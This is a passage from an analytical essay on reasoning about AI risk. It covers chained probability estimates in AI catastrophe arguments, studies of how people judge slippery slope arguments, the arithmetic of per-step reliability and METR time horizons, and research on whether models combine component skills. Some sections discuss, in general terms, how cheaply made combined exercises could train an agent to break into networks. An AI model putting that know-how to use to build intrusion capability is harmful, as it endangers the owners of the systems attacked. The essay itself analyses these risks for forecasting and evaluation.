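Soares suspects that the 5% is mostly a product of the method. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will put each step at around 50%, so any argument with *n* steps will come out at around 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He thinks the later probabilities should be much closer to 100%, because a world in which the first few stages have happened probably contains some force that drives the rest. As a check, he suggests treating survival as the outcome that needs several things to go right. Suppose survival requires twenty years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). The chance of survival is then 22.5%. Soares uses these numbers as an illustration,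 not as his own estimate.

Carlsmith anticipated some of this in his report. He warns that people may not adjust enough for the earlier premises, that the number of premises can affect the answer, and that a catastrophe could happen without all six. He would add a percentage point or two for that last possibility. He also redid the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Soares's formula predicts 12.5%, so this result counts against it, but only slightly, because Carlsmith admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

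In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says that some claims really do have many separate parts. For example, nobody should expect to win the lottery and, just afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He recommends dividing a claim where its real uncertainties lie, and treating any factor that links several premises as a separate premise. He also doubts that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions. But he partly concedes the point about correlation between premises. He had been thinking of revising his fifth premise, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage is more likely to be one where people lose power altogether.

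Soares also multiplies six numbers and gets 69%, so multiplication can't be the main reason the two men disagree. They differ most on the third and fifth premises, which concern how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain the damage. Settling those differences requires evidence about AI and about how institutions respond to disasters.

Carlsmith never put much weight on the exact figure. His low and high inputs gave results from 1% to 40%, and by May 2022 his overall estimate had passed 10%. AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that his first premise now looks much more likely than the 65% he gave it. Raising it to 100% without changing the other premises increases the product only from 5% to 8%. But his 40% for the third premise partly allowed for fifty years of progress on the problem. If the systems arrive decades early, that figure should rise too, and at 60%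 the product would be 12%. The product would still estimate only how likely the end state is, not how much any one release adds to that likelihood.

A similar dispute arose over the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. He gave ordinary training a 70% chance of making advanced AI safe and, if it failed, gave more sophisticated methods a 70% chance of succeeding. He said he had conditioned each stage on the failure of the earlier safeguards. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that saying so doesn't guarantee that he had done it. The two 70% figures illustrate the difficulty. The later methods would be better, but if ordinary training had failed, the problem would probably also be harder than expected.

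Moderate-sounding numbers can inflate a risk just as easily. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels reasonable for a year like 2093. Over the century, that compounds to a 63% chance of catastrophe. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the general error of listing many routes to an outcome when any one of them would be enough. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one leads to the outcome. An opponent of AI regulation can make a stifling regime look inevitable by listing every way a small rule might grow, and a critic of AI can do the same for catastrophe.

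### How people judge these arguments

Psychologists have tested whether people weigh slippery slope arguments roughly in line with decision theory. In the 2006 paper, Corner and colleagues gave sixty Cardiff psychology students four arguments each, on identity cards, voluntary euthanasia, newspaper supplies to a small shop, and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. The end state was either likely or unlikely, and either moderately or very bad. In the likely version of the euthanasia argument, doctors would struggle to write clear guidelines about whom they could help to die. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students rated arguments as more convincing when the end state was more likely and when it was worse. Decision theory also predicts that probability should matter more when the harm is greater. That effect wasn't statistically significant in this study, though the researchers report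 finding it in later work.

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, confirmed the effect of probability and examined how people judge it. They found that an argument is stronger when the two ends of the slope are similar, because people are then more likely to put both in the same category. By this standard, a warning that legalizing one class of drugs will lead to legalizing the next is stronger than a warning that it will lead to legalizing automatic weapons.

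An experiment in the 2006 paper illustrates the mechanism. Students read about a Finnish scheme that protects land with unusually many species of large animal. Areas with 224 and 259 species qualified, while areas with 114 and 149 did not. One group also learned that an area with 194 species qualified, and the other that an area with 218 did. Both groups then considered an area with 179. The closest example for the first group was the area with 194, which had qualified, but for the second it was the area with 149, which had not. One borderline decision could therefore change how the next case looked. In the 2011 experiments, putting similar items in the same category made slippery slope arguments stronger, and people who were more confident about the classification found the arguments more convincing. Legislators and voters also classify new cases by comparing them with old ones, so some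 slippery slopes have a real basis, although the experiments don't measure how often one law actually leads to another.

People also often infer from a slippery slope argument that the speaker opposes the first step. For *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change*, Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016) wrote 24 such arguments and asked 23 people what they could infer about the speaker's attitude. On average, people inferred opposition from 77% of the arguments. They then tracked the eyes of 24 students who read the arguments in short stories. Students took about 2.2 seconds to get past the predicted outcome if the story had presented the speaker as a supporter of the proposal, and about 1.9 seconds if it had presented her as an opponent or left her view open. Another 45 students found the arguments less persuasive when they contradicted the speaker's known views, but on average didn't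 find them persuasive in any of the three versions of the story.

In another study, 45 students put the average chance of the predicted outcome at 0.18, and at 0.25 if the first step happened. Haigh and colleagues conclude that the arguments raised the perceived chance of the outcome. But the students gave both figures after reading each argument, so the gap doesn't show that reading it changed their minds. The 0.18 also covers both the case where the first step happens and the case where it doesn't, so it isn't *p*₀. If students thought the first step had an even chance, their estimate without it would be 0.11, because 0.18 is halfway between 0.11 and 0.25. The difference that matters for the decision would then be 0.14, twice the gap in the ratings. An increase of either size could justify opposing the first step if the outcome were bad enough. Haigh and colleagues think this may be why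 the speaker's opposition came across so clearly even though the outcome still seemed unlikely.

Some people are also more receptive to slippery slope arguments than others. *"And the Next Thing You Know . . ."* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025) reports 15 studies with participants from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. In most of the studies, participants rated everyday arguments, such as the claim that eating one cookie today will lead to eating ten tomorrow and soon to gaining fifteen pounds. More conservative people rated the arguments as more logical, with an average correlation of 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in ratings. People with more extreme views, on the left or the right, showed no consistent difference from moderates.

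In one study of 500 people, half read complete arguments, such as that if Dan spends an extra $5 today, he will spend an extra $20 tomorrow and soon be broke. The other half read versions without the middle step. People rated the complete arguments as more logical, and conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals only for those. If the ratings were judgements of probability, they would be backwards, because Dan can't be more likely to go broke by way of spending $20 tomorrow than to go broke by any route. But the middle step also supplies an explanation, and people may have been rating that. An extra step can therefore make an argument more appealing while making its prediction less likely.

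Anderson and colleagues attribute the political difference partly to intuitive thinking. In another study, they told some participants to think carefully and made them wait ten seconds before answering. Average ratings fell from 4.49 to 4.00 on a nine-point scale. The fall was about a full point among conservatives and small among liberals, but the difference between the two effects wasn't statistically significant. These results don't show which group judges better, because the researchers had no data on how often eating more cookies leads to weight gain, and someone who rated every argument as illogical would also reject the good ones. The researchers also deliberately avoided political topics in these ratings, so the results are a poor guide to who would accept a slippery slope argument about AI releases or AI rules.

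### A slippery slope argument against slippery slope arguments

If people judge slippery slope arguments badly, it might be safer to give them up. Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, defends this conclusion with a slippery slope argument. He says such arguments rely on people being imperfect at making distinctions and acting on them. A critic opposes a harmless step because people who accept it will end up accepting harmful ones too. But people are also imperfect at judging which distinctions they can maintain, so they will confuse good slippery slope arguments with bad ones. If they allow themselves the good ones, they will slide into using the bad ones, so they should use none.

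Corner and Hahn reply that this argument fails on both conceptual and empirical grounds. Its weak point is the assumption that people who are bad at some distinctions will also be bad at this one. Someone may have no idea where to draw the line on voluntary euthanasia and still see that legal cannabis won't lead to legal machine guns. The Cardiff students made at least some of the right distinctions, since they gave lower ratings to arguments with less likely or less harmful end states. But their cases were invented, and the experimenters had spelled out the probabilities, which politicians seldom do for voters.

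Enoch's argument is itself a slippery slope argument, so it has to pass the same test as the others. Using good slippery slope arguments would have to lead people to use more bad ones, and the harm from those would have to outweigh the value of the warnings lost by giving up the good ones. None of these experiments measured that increase in bad arguments. The lost warnings are easier to identify. Without slippery slope arguments, LaFollette's counsellor could still tell a recovering alcoholic to refuse a single drink, but he couldn't give the risk of a second drink as the reason.

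## How small gains in reliability become large gains in reach

An agent can steal data by combining office skills that are each harmless. A developer that tests those skills separately and concludes that the model is harmless commits the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each part is true of the whole.

Reasoning from parts to whole sometimes works. If no part of a machine contains lead, the machine contains no lead. It also works for harms that add up. If each of ten food additives shortens life by at most a day, and they don't affect one another, eating all ten shortens it by at most ten days. The reasoning fails when the harm depends on the parts working together. If a vault needs two keys, a thief with either key alone can take nothing. Adding those two results gives zero, but a thief with both keys can empty the vault.

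If one failed step ruins an agent's whole task, the chances of success at each step multiply, as they do in a long slippery slope argument. A modest gain at every step then produces a much larger gain overall. An agent that gets each of five independent steps right 80% of the time finishes the task 33% of the time. At 90% per step, it finishes 59% of the time. Rules can combine in the same way. If a building project needs twenty independent approvals, and officials grant each one 95% of the time, only 36% of projects get all twenty. A regulator who defends every approval as a formality overlooks their combined effect.

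### The arithmetic of long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how accuracy on single steps limits the length of the tasks a model can finish. Let *p* be the chance that the model gets one step right. Its chance of getting two right is *p*², and its chance of getting *t* steps right in a row is *p*ᵗ. To find the length of task it completes at a success rate *s*, set *p*ᵗ equal to *s* and take logarithms:

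*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

The table applies this formula to three levels of accuracy. The last three columns give the approximate number of steps at which the chance of finishing falls to 99%, 50% and 1%.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps at 99% success | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 1% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | fewer than 1 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 1 | 69 | 458 |
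| 0.999 | 90% | 10 | 693 | 4,603 |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 is a gain of nine percentage points, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 is a gain of less than one. Each change makes the tasks the model can complete 50% of the time about ten times longer, because each cuts the error rate to a tenth. For an accurate model, that length in steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

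Progress can therefore seem to be running out on a test of single steps while the length of task a model can complete is still growing exponentially. If a model started with one-step tasks and doubled their length every year, it would need per-step accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% in successive years to complete half its tasks. Its yearly gain in accuracy would shrink from 21 percentage points to 4.

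For a task of fixed length, the formula produces a threshold effect. If the task has a hundred steps, raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the chance of finishing from almost nothing to 0.6%. Raising it to 0.99 increases the chance to 37%. The chance climbs from 5% to 95% as accuracy rises from 0.9705 to 0.9995. With a thousand steps, the same climb happens between 0.997 and 0.99995.

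The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of success regardless of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes its answer one piece at a time, so on these assumptions its errors accumulate. Sinha and colleagues use the same arithmetic to make a more optimistic point, but they offer it only as an illustration.

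Self-correction can greatly increase the number of steps an agent can finish. If an agent that is 99% accurate at each step notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9%, and the number of steps it can finish with a 50% chance of success rises from about 69 to about 693. A programmer's agent can correct itself by running the code and fixing what breaks, but an intruder's agent may not get the chance if its error sets off an alarm.

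### What happened when models tried

To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they gave it one of the words, and it had to look up the number and add it to a running total. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through fifteen turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 0.955 per turn would produce that result, but Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

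One reason is that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even when the record contained no mistakes, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which suggests that a long record alone makes the task harder. Adding mistakes lowered accuracy further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, largely overcame the problem with length but still made more errors after seeing their own. The researchers suggest that this happens because language models learn to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

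Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't show this effect. They were about as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models that didn't reason in writing, deleting the history also helped, but telling them to check their own work only partly solved the problem.

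Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. The researchers measured how many words' values a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest open models they tried managed no more than six. Four reasoning models from 2025, since replaced by newer ones, managed far more: 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. If their errors were independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about one error in 540 steps and GPT-5 about one in 9,750. Most tests of single steps would miss the difference between those accuracies, 99.8% and 99.99%, yet GPT-5 could handle a list eighteen times as long.

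Reasoning doesn't make accuracy constant, however. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran four experiments in which two open reasoning models were given a shorter and a longer version of a task that began with the same steps. In every experiment, doubling the number of steps lowered the models' accuracy on these shared steps. Much of the drop seems to come from the longer lists they had to search. Anyone who measures accuracy on short tasks and then applies the formula is therefore likely to overestimate how long a task the model can finish, unless the model is also good at catching its mistakes.

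### METR's time horizons

Adding up numbers is a poor guide to how much real work a model can do. The best-known measure of that is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

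An agent's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems in a row don't count as a thousand-hour task, because METR wants work that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since then. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

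Error rates offer a simple explanation for such growth. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that if longer tasks just have more steps, the horizon is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate. A model's error rate tends to fall by a fixed proportion each time developers multiply its training compute by a fixed factor. They have been increasing compute exponentially, so the horizon should grow exponentially too, even as accuracy slowly approaches 100%.

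METR's November tasks also included work that requires judgment, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This gap isn't surprising, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics. A critic therefore can't simply apply the 3.6-month figure to every dangerous activity. The figure is better evidence about breaking into a computer network, where an agent can tell whether it has got in, than about running a long political deception.

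Outside software engineering, the time a task takes people is also a weaker guide to how hard it is for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on everyday computer work. Of the tasks that took people more than two hours, 76% were hard for the agents, but so were 44% of those that took people less than thirty minutes.

### What a doubling means

Doublings of an AI system's time horizon do not all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated how difficult each task was for AI from which systems solved it. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time a task takes humans over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes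 to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

The correction mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and their own ability scores for each system, once rescaled, almost matched METR's horizons. Their point matters more for the future, because nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily with length for tasks that take people more than about thirty hours. Horizons could leap without much gain in ability if difficulty levels off again for a stretch, or barely move despite a real gain if it rises steeply.

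The human times are another weak point. METR treats each as exact, but of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less robust. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that factor amounts to a little over four months of progress. A more serious possible bias, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test, is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time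 itself could be wrong.

The results have also become more sensitive to the analysis as models solve more of the tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A trend's good fit to past data is also weak evidence of how well it will predict future progress. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four different trends to the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

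Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart already fail to match reality. At an 80% success rate, one such extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. Naam's ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data on its internal AI use, and about 9 minutes from Google's. Part of this gap may come from tasks that no agent could do. Suppose 19% of the tasks staff hand over are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent would then have to succeed on almost 99% of the possible ones, and under the formula this alone would make the horizon about eighteen times shorter. Even so, Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a horizon as the length of job that someone can hand to an agent and leave unsupervised.

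METR's curve is also not enough to determine an agent's error rate. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one, and half of all tasks are easy. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. Its error rate never changes within a task, but these totals make its failure rate appear to fall from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, because it has already failed most of the hard tasks by then. Zhao proves that a curve like METR's can be compatible with error rates that fall, stay constant or rise as a task goes on.

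METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on every two-hour task.

### Smooth on one measure and sudden on another

An older dispute involved the same math. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On multi-digit arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero until their training compute passed a certain level, then improved sharply. If useful abilities could appear this way, dangerous ones presumably could too.

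Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) that the suddenness often came from how researchers scored answers. Most of the reported cases used measures that gave no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time, but at 90% per digit that rises to 59%. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore look closer to a jump when only whole answers are scored. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many digits were wrong, the improvement looked smooth.

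The jumps can still be harmful. Which measure matters depends on how much harm a partial success does. Someone with eleven characters of a twelve-character password is still locked out, so the harm depends on getting all twelve right and can rise abruptly. A slightly more convincing scam email will probably fool slightly more people, so the harm rises smoothly. Instructions for making a weapon fall in between, because an expert could repair a faulty step that would stop a beginner.

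The success rate that matters also depends on the user. METR reports horizons at 50% and 80%, though METR (2026) acknowledges that the 80% figure isn't a fully independent estimate, because both come from the same simple curve. A hospital might want 99%, and in the table an agent with an accuracy of 0.99 can manage only one step at that rate. But a criminal who loses nothing by failing might accept one success in a hundred, which lets the same agent manage 458 steps. A model could therefore be dangerous long before it was reliable enough for most businesses to trust.

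This assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which is often false. If an agent always fails a task, a criminal gains nothing by having it try again. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system attempted one of METR's tasks several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts at tasks of the same length were independent and equally likely to succeed.

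Schaeffer and colleagues' result is also encouraging in one way, because developers can use a measure that improves smoothly to anticipate an ability that seems to appear suddenly, perhaps well in advance. If errors halved every 3.6 months, as METR's trend would imply under the formula, the chance of completing a long task would take between seven and eight months to rise from 5% to 50%, and more than another year to reach 95%. A developer that kept testing the whole task would see its models' success rate rise over several releases. If it tested only the separate steps of a hundred-step attack, it would see accuracy rise by just three percentage points, from about 97% to just under 100%, while its models went from nearly always failing the attack to nearly always completing it.

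## Whether component skills combine into new abilities

The arithmetic of long tasks assumes that the agent knows which steps to take and in what order. An agent could be almost perfect at every office skill that data theft requires and still never steal any data, because it doesn't connect the password on one computer with the locked files on the next. Critics of AI releases often assume that a model with every component skill of a dangerous ability already has that ability, or soon will. Developers may instead assume that a model that fails at the whole task today is far from managing it. Researchers have recently tested both assumptions by controlling which skills a model practises and then asking it to combine them.

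### Two expectations from 2023

The number of possible skill combinations grows much faster than the number of skills. Ten thousand skills make about 50 million pairs and more than 400 trillion sets of four. No training text includes examples of every set, so a model that can handle even a tenth of the sets of four must be combining skills it has never seen together. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) argues that language models should become able to do this as they get bigger.

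Their theory assumes that each passage of text requires a few randomly chosen skills. It relies on the observation that making a model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the model's avoidable errors in predicting text, and it assumes that these errors track failures to understand. Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages and its larger successor 5%. If the passages are joined in pairs, the successor misunderstands something in at most 10% of the pairs. A pair of passages draws on random pairs of skills just as a single passage draws on single skills. The theory therefore guarantees the successor at least as much competence on pairs of skills as it guaranteed the original model on single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four.

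A critic can't use this theorem to show that component skills will combine into dangerous abilities. It covers combinations of skills that occur at random in the kind of text the model trained on, and the steps of a cyberattack aren't a random selection. It also concerns understanding a passage, which is usually easier than carrying out a plan.

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could combine skills. They listed 101 skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling, then asked models to write a few sentences on a random topic using several random skills. GPT-4's best of three attempts got full marks on 94% of requests with two skills, 52% with four and 29% with six. Most other models already struggled with three.

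GPT-4 probably hadn't copied these answers. When Yu and colleagues removed the most common skills and deducted points for naming a skill outright, GPT-4 still succeeded on 8% of six-skill requests. They estimated that training text would contain at most about 0.1% of those combinations, so nearly all the successes must have been new. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently in text, which they could check only for pairs, and it uses a public text collection instead of GPT-4's own training data.

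Others expected the opposite, that models mostly match familiar patterns. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right, although each needs only single-digit products, carrying and addition. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples showed every step. They also found that a model can get part of an answer right without having learned the method. For example, 347 × 589 must end in 3 because 7 × 9 is 63, so a correct last digit doesn't show that a model can multiply.

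These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. A writer can add a red herring to a sentence without first getting the metaphor right, but in multiplication each step uses the results of earlier ones. Data theft is more like multiplication in this respect. Both studies tested models that developers have long since replaced, and neither could fully control what the models had been trained on.

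### Practising the parts and practising the whole

To get that control, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote thousands of fictional biographies for *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. They used them to teach a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, two skills: recalling facts from its training and using new facts from its instructions. Combined questions require both skills. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a company's new chief editor. The model might read who the editor is in its instructions, then recall the partner and the partner's job from its training.

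The table gives the percentage of combined questions that the model answered correctly after four kinds of training. A "relation" is a link such as *spouse* or *business partner*.

| Training | Familiar sequences of relations | New sequences of familiar relations | Sequences with a relation absent from all training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples of each skill separately | 35 | 28 | 24 |
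| The same skills, partly by reinforcement learning | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Worked examples of each skill, then reinforcement learning on combined questions | 73 | 61 | 51 |
| Worked examples of combined questions only | 90 | 76 | 18 |

A model with both skills failed most of the combined questions, and reinforcement learning on the separate skills didn't change that. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions roughly doubled its scores, and even fifty combined examples brought a clear improvement. The same training helped much less when the model had learned only one of the two skills beforehand. Even with 512 attempts at each question, the model from before this training solved fewer questions than the trained model, so the gain was more than an increase in consistency.

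Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model must have the component skills before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. Their evidence is strongest for unfamiliar relations. On new sequences of familiar relations, a model trained only on combined questions scored 76%, presumably because it had picked up the component skills along the way. Its score of 18% in the last column is uncertain, since the paper gives 8% elsewhere. After reinforcement learning on combined questions, both kinds of model scored about 67% on new sequences of familiar relations, but on unfamiliar relations the model that had learned the skills separately scored 51% and the other scored 33%.

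*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of practice more directly, using 24 simple operations on strings of text. A model first trained on worked examples that chained three operations, then had 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single operations or chains of three. Its accuracy on chains of four that it had never seen rose from 4.8% to 14.8% after practice on single operations, and to 42.6%, almost four times the gain, after practice on chains of three.

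Kong and colleagues also left eight of the operations out of the reinforcement learning, and the model then did worse on chains that used them. Practising the eight singly did little to fix this for longer chains, but practising them within chains mostly fixed it. They infer that a model must learn to pass results between operations, which they call *routing*, as well as learning the operations themselves. In a chain of three, for example, the last operation might use only the first result, or both earlier ones. Routing is therefore a component skill too, and it is easy to leave off a list of skills. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points to a related difficulty, recognising which skill fits which step.

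*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training a model on combined tasks also improves the separate skills involved, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

### Some combinations come sooner than others

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied which combinations of skills a model learns first. They used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained models on puzzles with three or four numbers. The largest model, with seven billion parameters, then solved 75% of five-number puzzles and 45% of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 tries. In a separate run, the researchers withheld every puzzle with a solution of the form A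 ÷ B + C or a four-number extension of that form, and a model still learned to produce those solutions.

Difficulty depended on the shape of the solution as well as its length. Among four-number solutions built around a division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time when there were two numbers on each side of the division, but only 61% of the time with forms such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), where it has to commit to the first division before working out the complicated part. The gap was much smaller in the largest model, 91% against 80%. If agents learn in the same order, they will master tasks that split into even halves before tasks, such as a long deception, in which an early step makes sense only because of an elaborate later one.

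The models also produced most kinds of five-number solution at least once well before they could use them reliably. An isolated success is therefore an early sign of an ability, and a developer that dismisses it as luck may miss the warning.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report that a model learned to combine skills after practising them only separately. They trained a model with four billion parameters to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. The training problems included features such as a moving container, gravity or several balls, but never more than one at a time. After training, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features, such as a moving container with gravity, up from almost none before.

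The same model still scored near zero on qualitatively new problems, such as those where special starting conditions make the ball repeat its path perfectly. It also did poorly on much harder versions of the problems it had practised, where its scores fell to single digits. So the training had taught it to combine known pieces but had helped little with problems that required an unfamiliar idea.

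The results were different in mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier test that Sun and colleagues built on, also trained models on single skills and tested them on combinations. Models often scored above 69% on each skill but failed almost every time a solution had to integrate two. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of code. A programmer can add a gravity module to a moving-container module without a new idea, whereas a mathematical problem may need one. Pretraining may also contribute, because a model that has read a lot of code has probably seen many programs that join such modules.

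### Why a missing ability can arrive suddenly

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model already had each mathematical skill needed for a chain of problems. Reinforcement learning alone on chains of three to five problems brought no improvement, but when the model had first been given worked examples of two-problem chains, it improved substantially on the longer chains.

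A likely explanation is that this kind of training works only if the model sometimes succeeds. The model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens whatever the successful attempts did, so there is nothing to strengthen if every attempt fails. Cheng and colleagues' model already answered at least 24% of the combined questions, so it had plenty of successes to learn from.

This need for an occasional success produces a threshold effect. Suppose a task requires five component skills, and a model applies each correctly 25% of the time, independently. It completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. With sixteen attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one success is 1.6%, so training will usually have no success to reward. If the model improves to 75% on each skill, it completes the task 24% of the time and has a 99% chance of at least one success in sixteen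 attempts. Improving the component skills can therefore make the whole task learnable, even if the model hasn't yet practised it.

Developers can also get past the threshold by rewarding partial progress. Sun and colleagues gave a model a family of programming puzzles in a language they had invented, and it failed every one, even with 128 attempts at each. They first rewarded it for each test its program passed, and then only for programs that passed them all. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Then its success rate jumped, and it eventually solved the whole family. On a harder family, the model stayed at zero throughout the same training. A score of zero is therefore poor evidence about how much more training a model needs.

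### What a critic can conclude

A model with all the component skills may still lack the combined ability. Cheng and colleagues' model had both skills but failed most of the combined questions. Such a failure doesn't show that we are safe, though, since fifty examples or a few hundred training steps made a large difference. A critic who points to component skills should also identify what is missing, how much effort it would take to add, and who would add it.

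Training exercises that combine skills can cost very little to make. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to join two ordinary mathematics problems, so that the answer to one becomes a number in the other. A set of 12,000 problems yields up to 144 million ordered pairs, and the researchers built a training set of about 199,000 combined problems. A computer can check the final answers, so nobody has to write out solutions. Someone who wanted to train an agent to break into networks could make combined exercises in a similar way, because a program can check whether the agent got in. The method would be far more expensive for a biological weapon, because checking the result requires a laboratory.

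Someone still has to train the model to combine its skills, so the effect of a release depends on who can do that training. If a developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone with the right exercises can do it, so releasing a harmless model may still considerably raise the chance of the end state. If the developer keeps the parameters private, outsiders depend on whatever training it chooses to offer.

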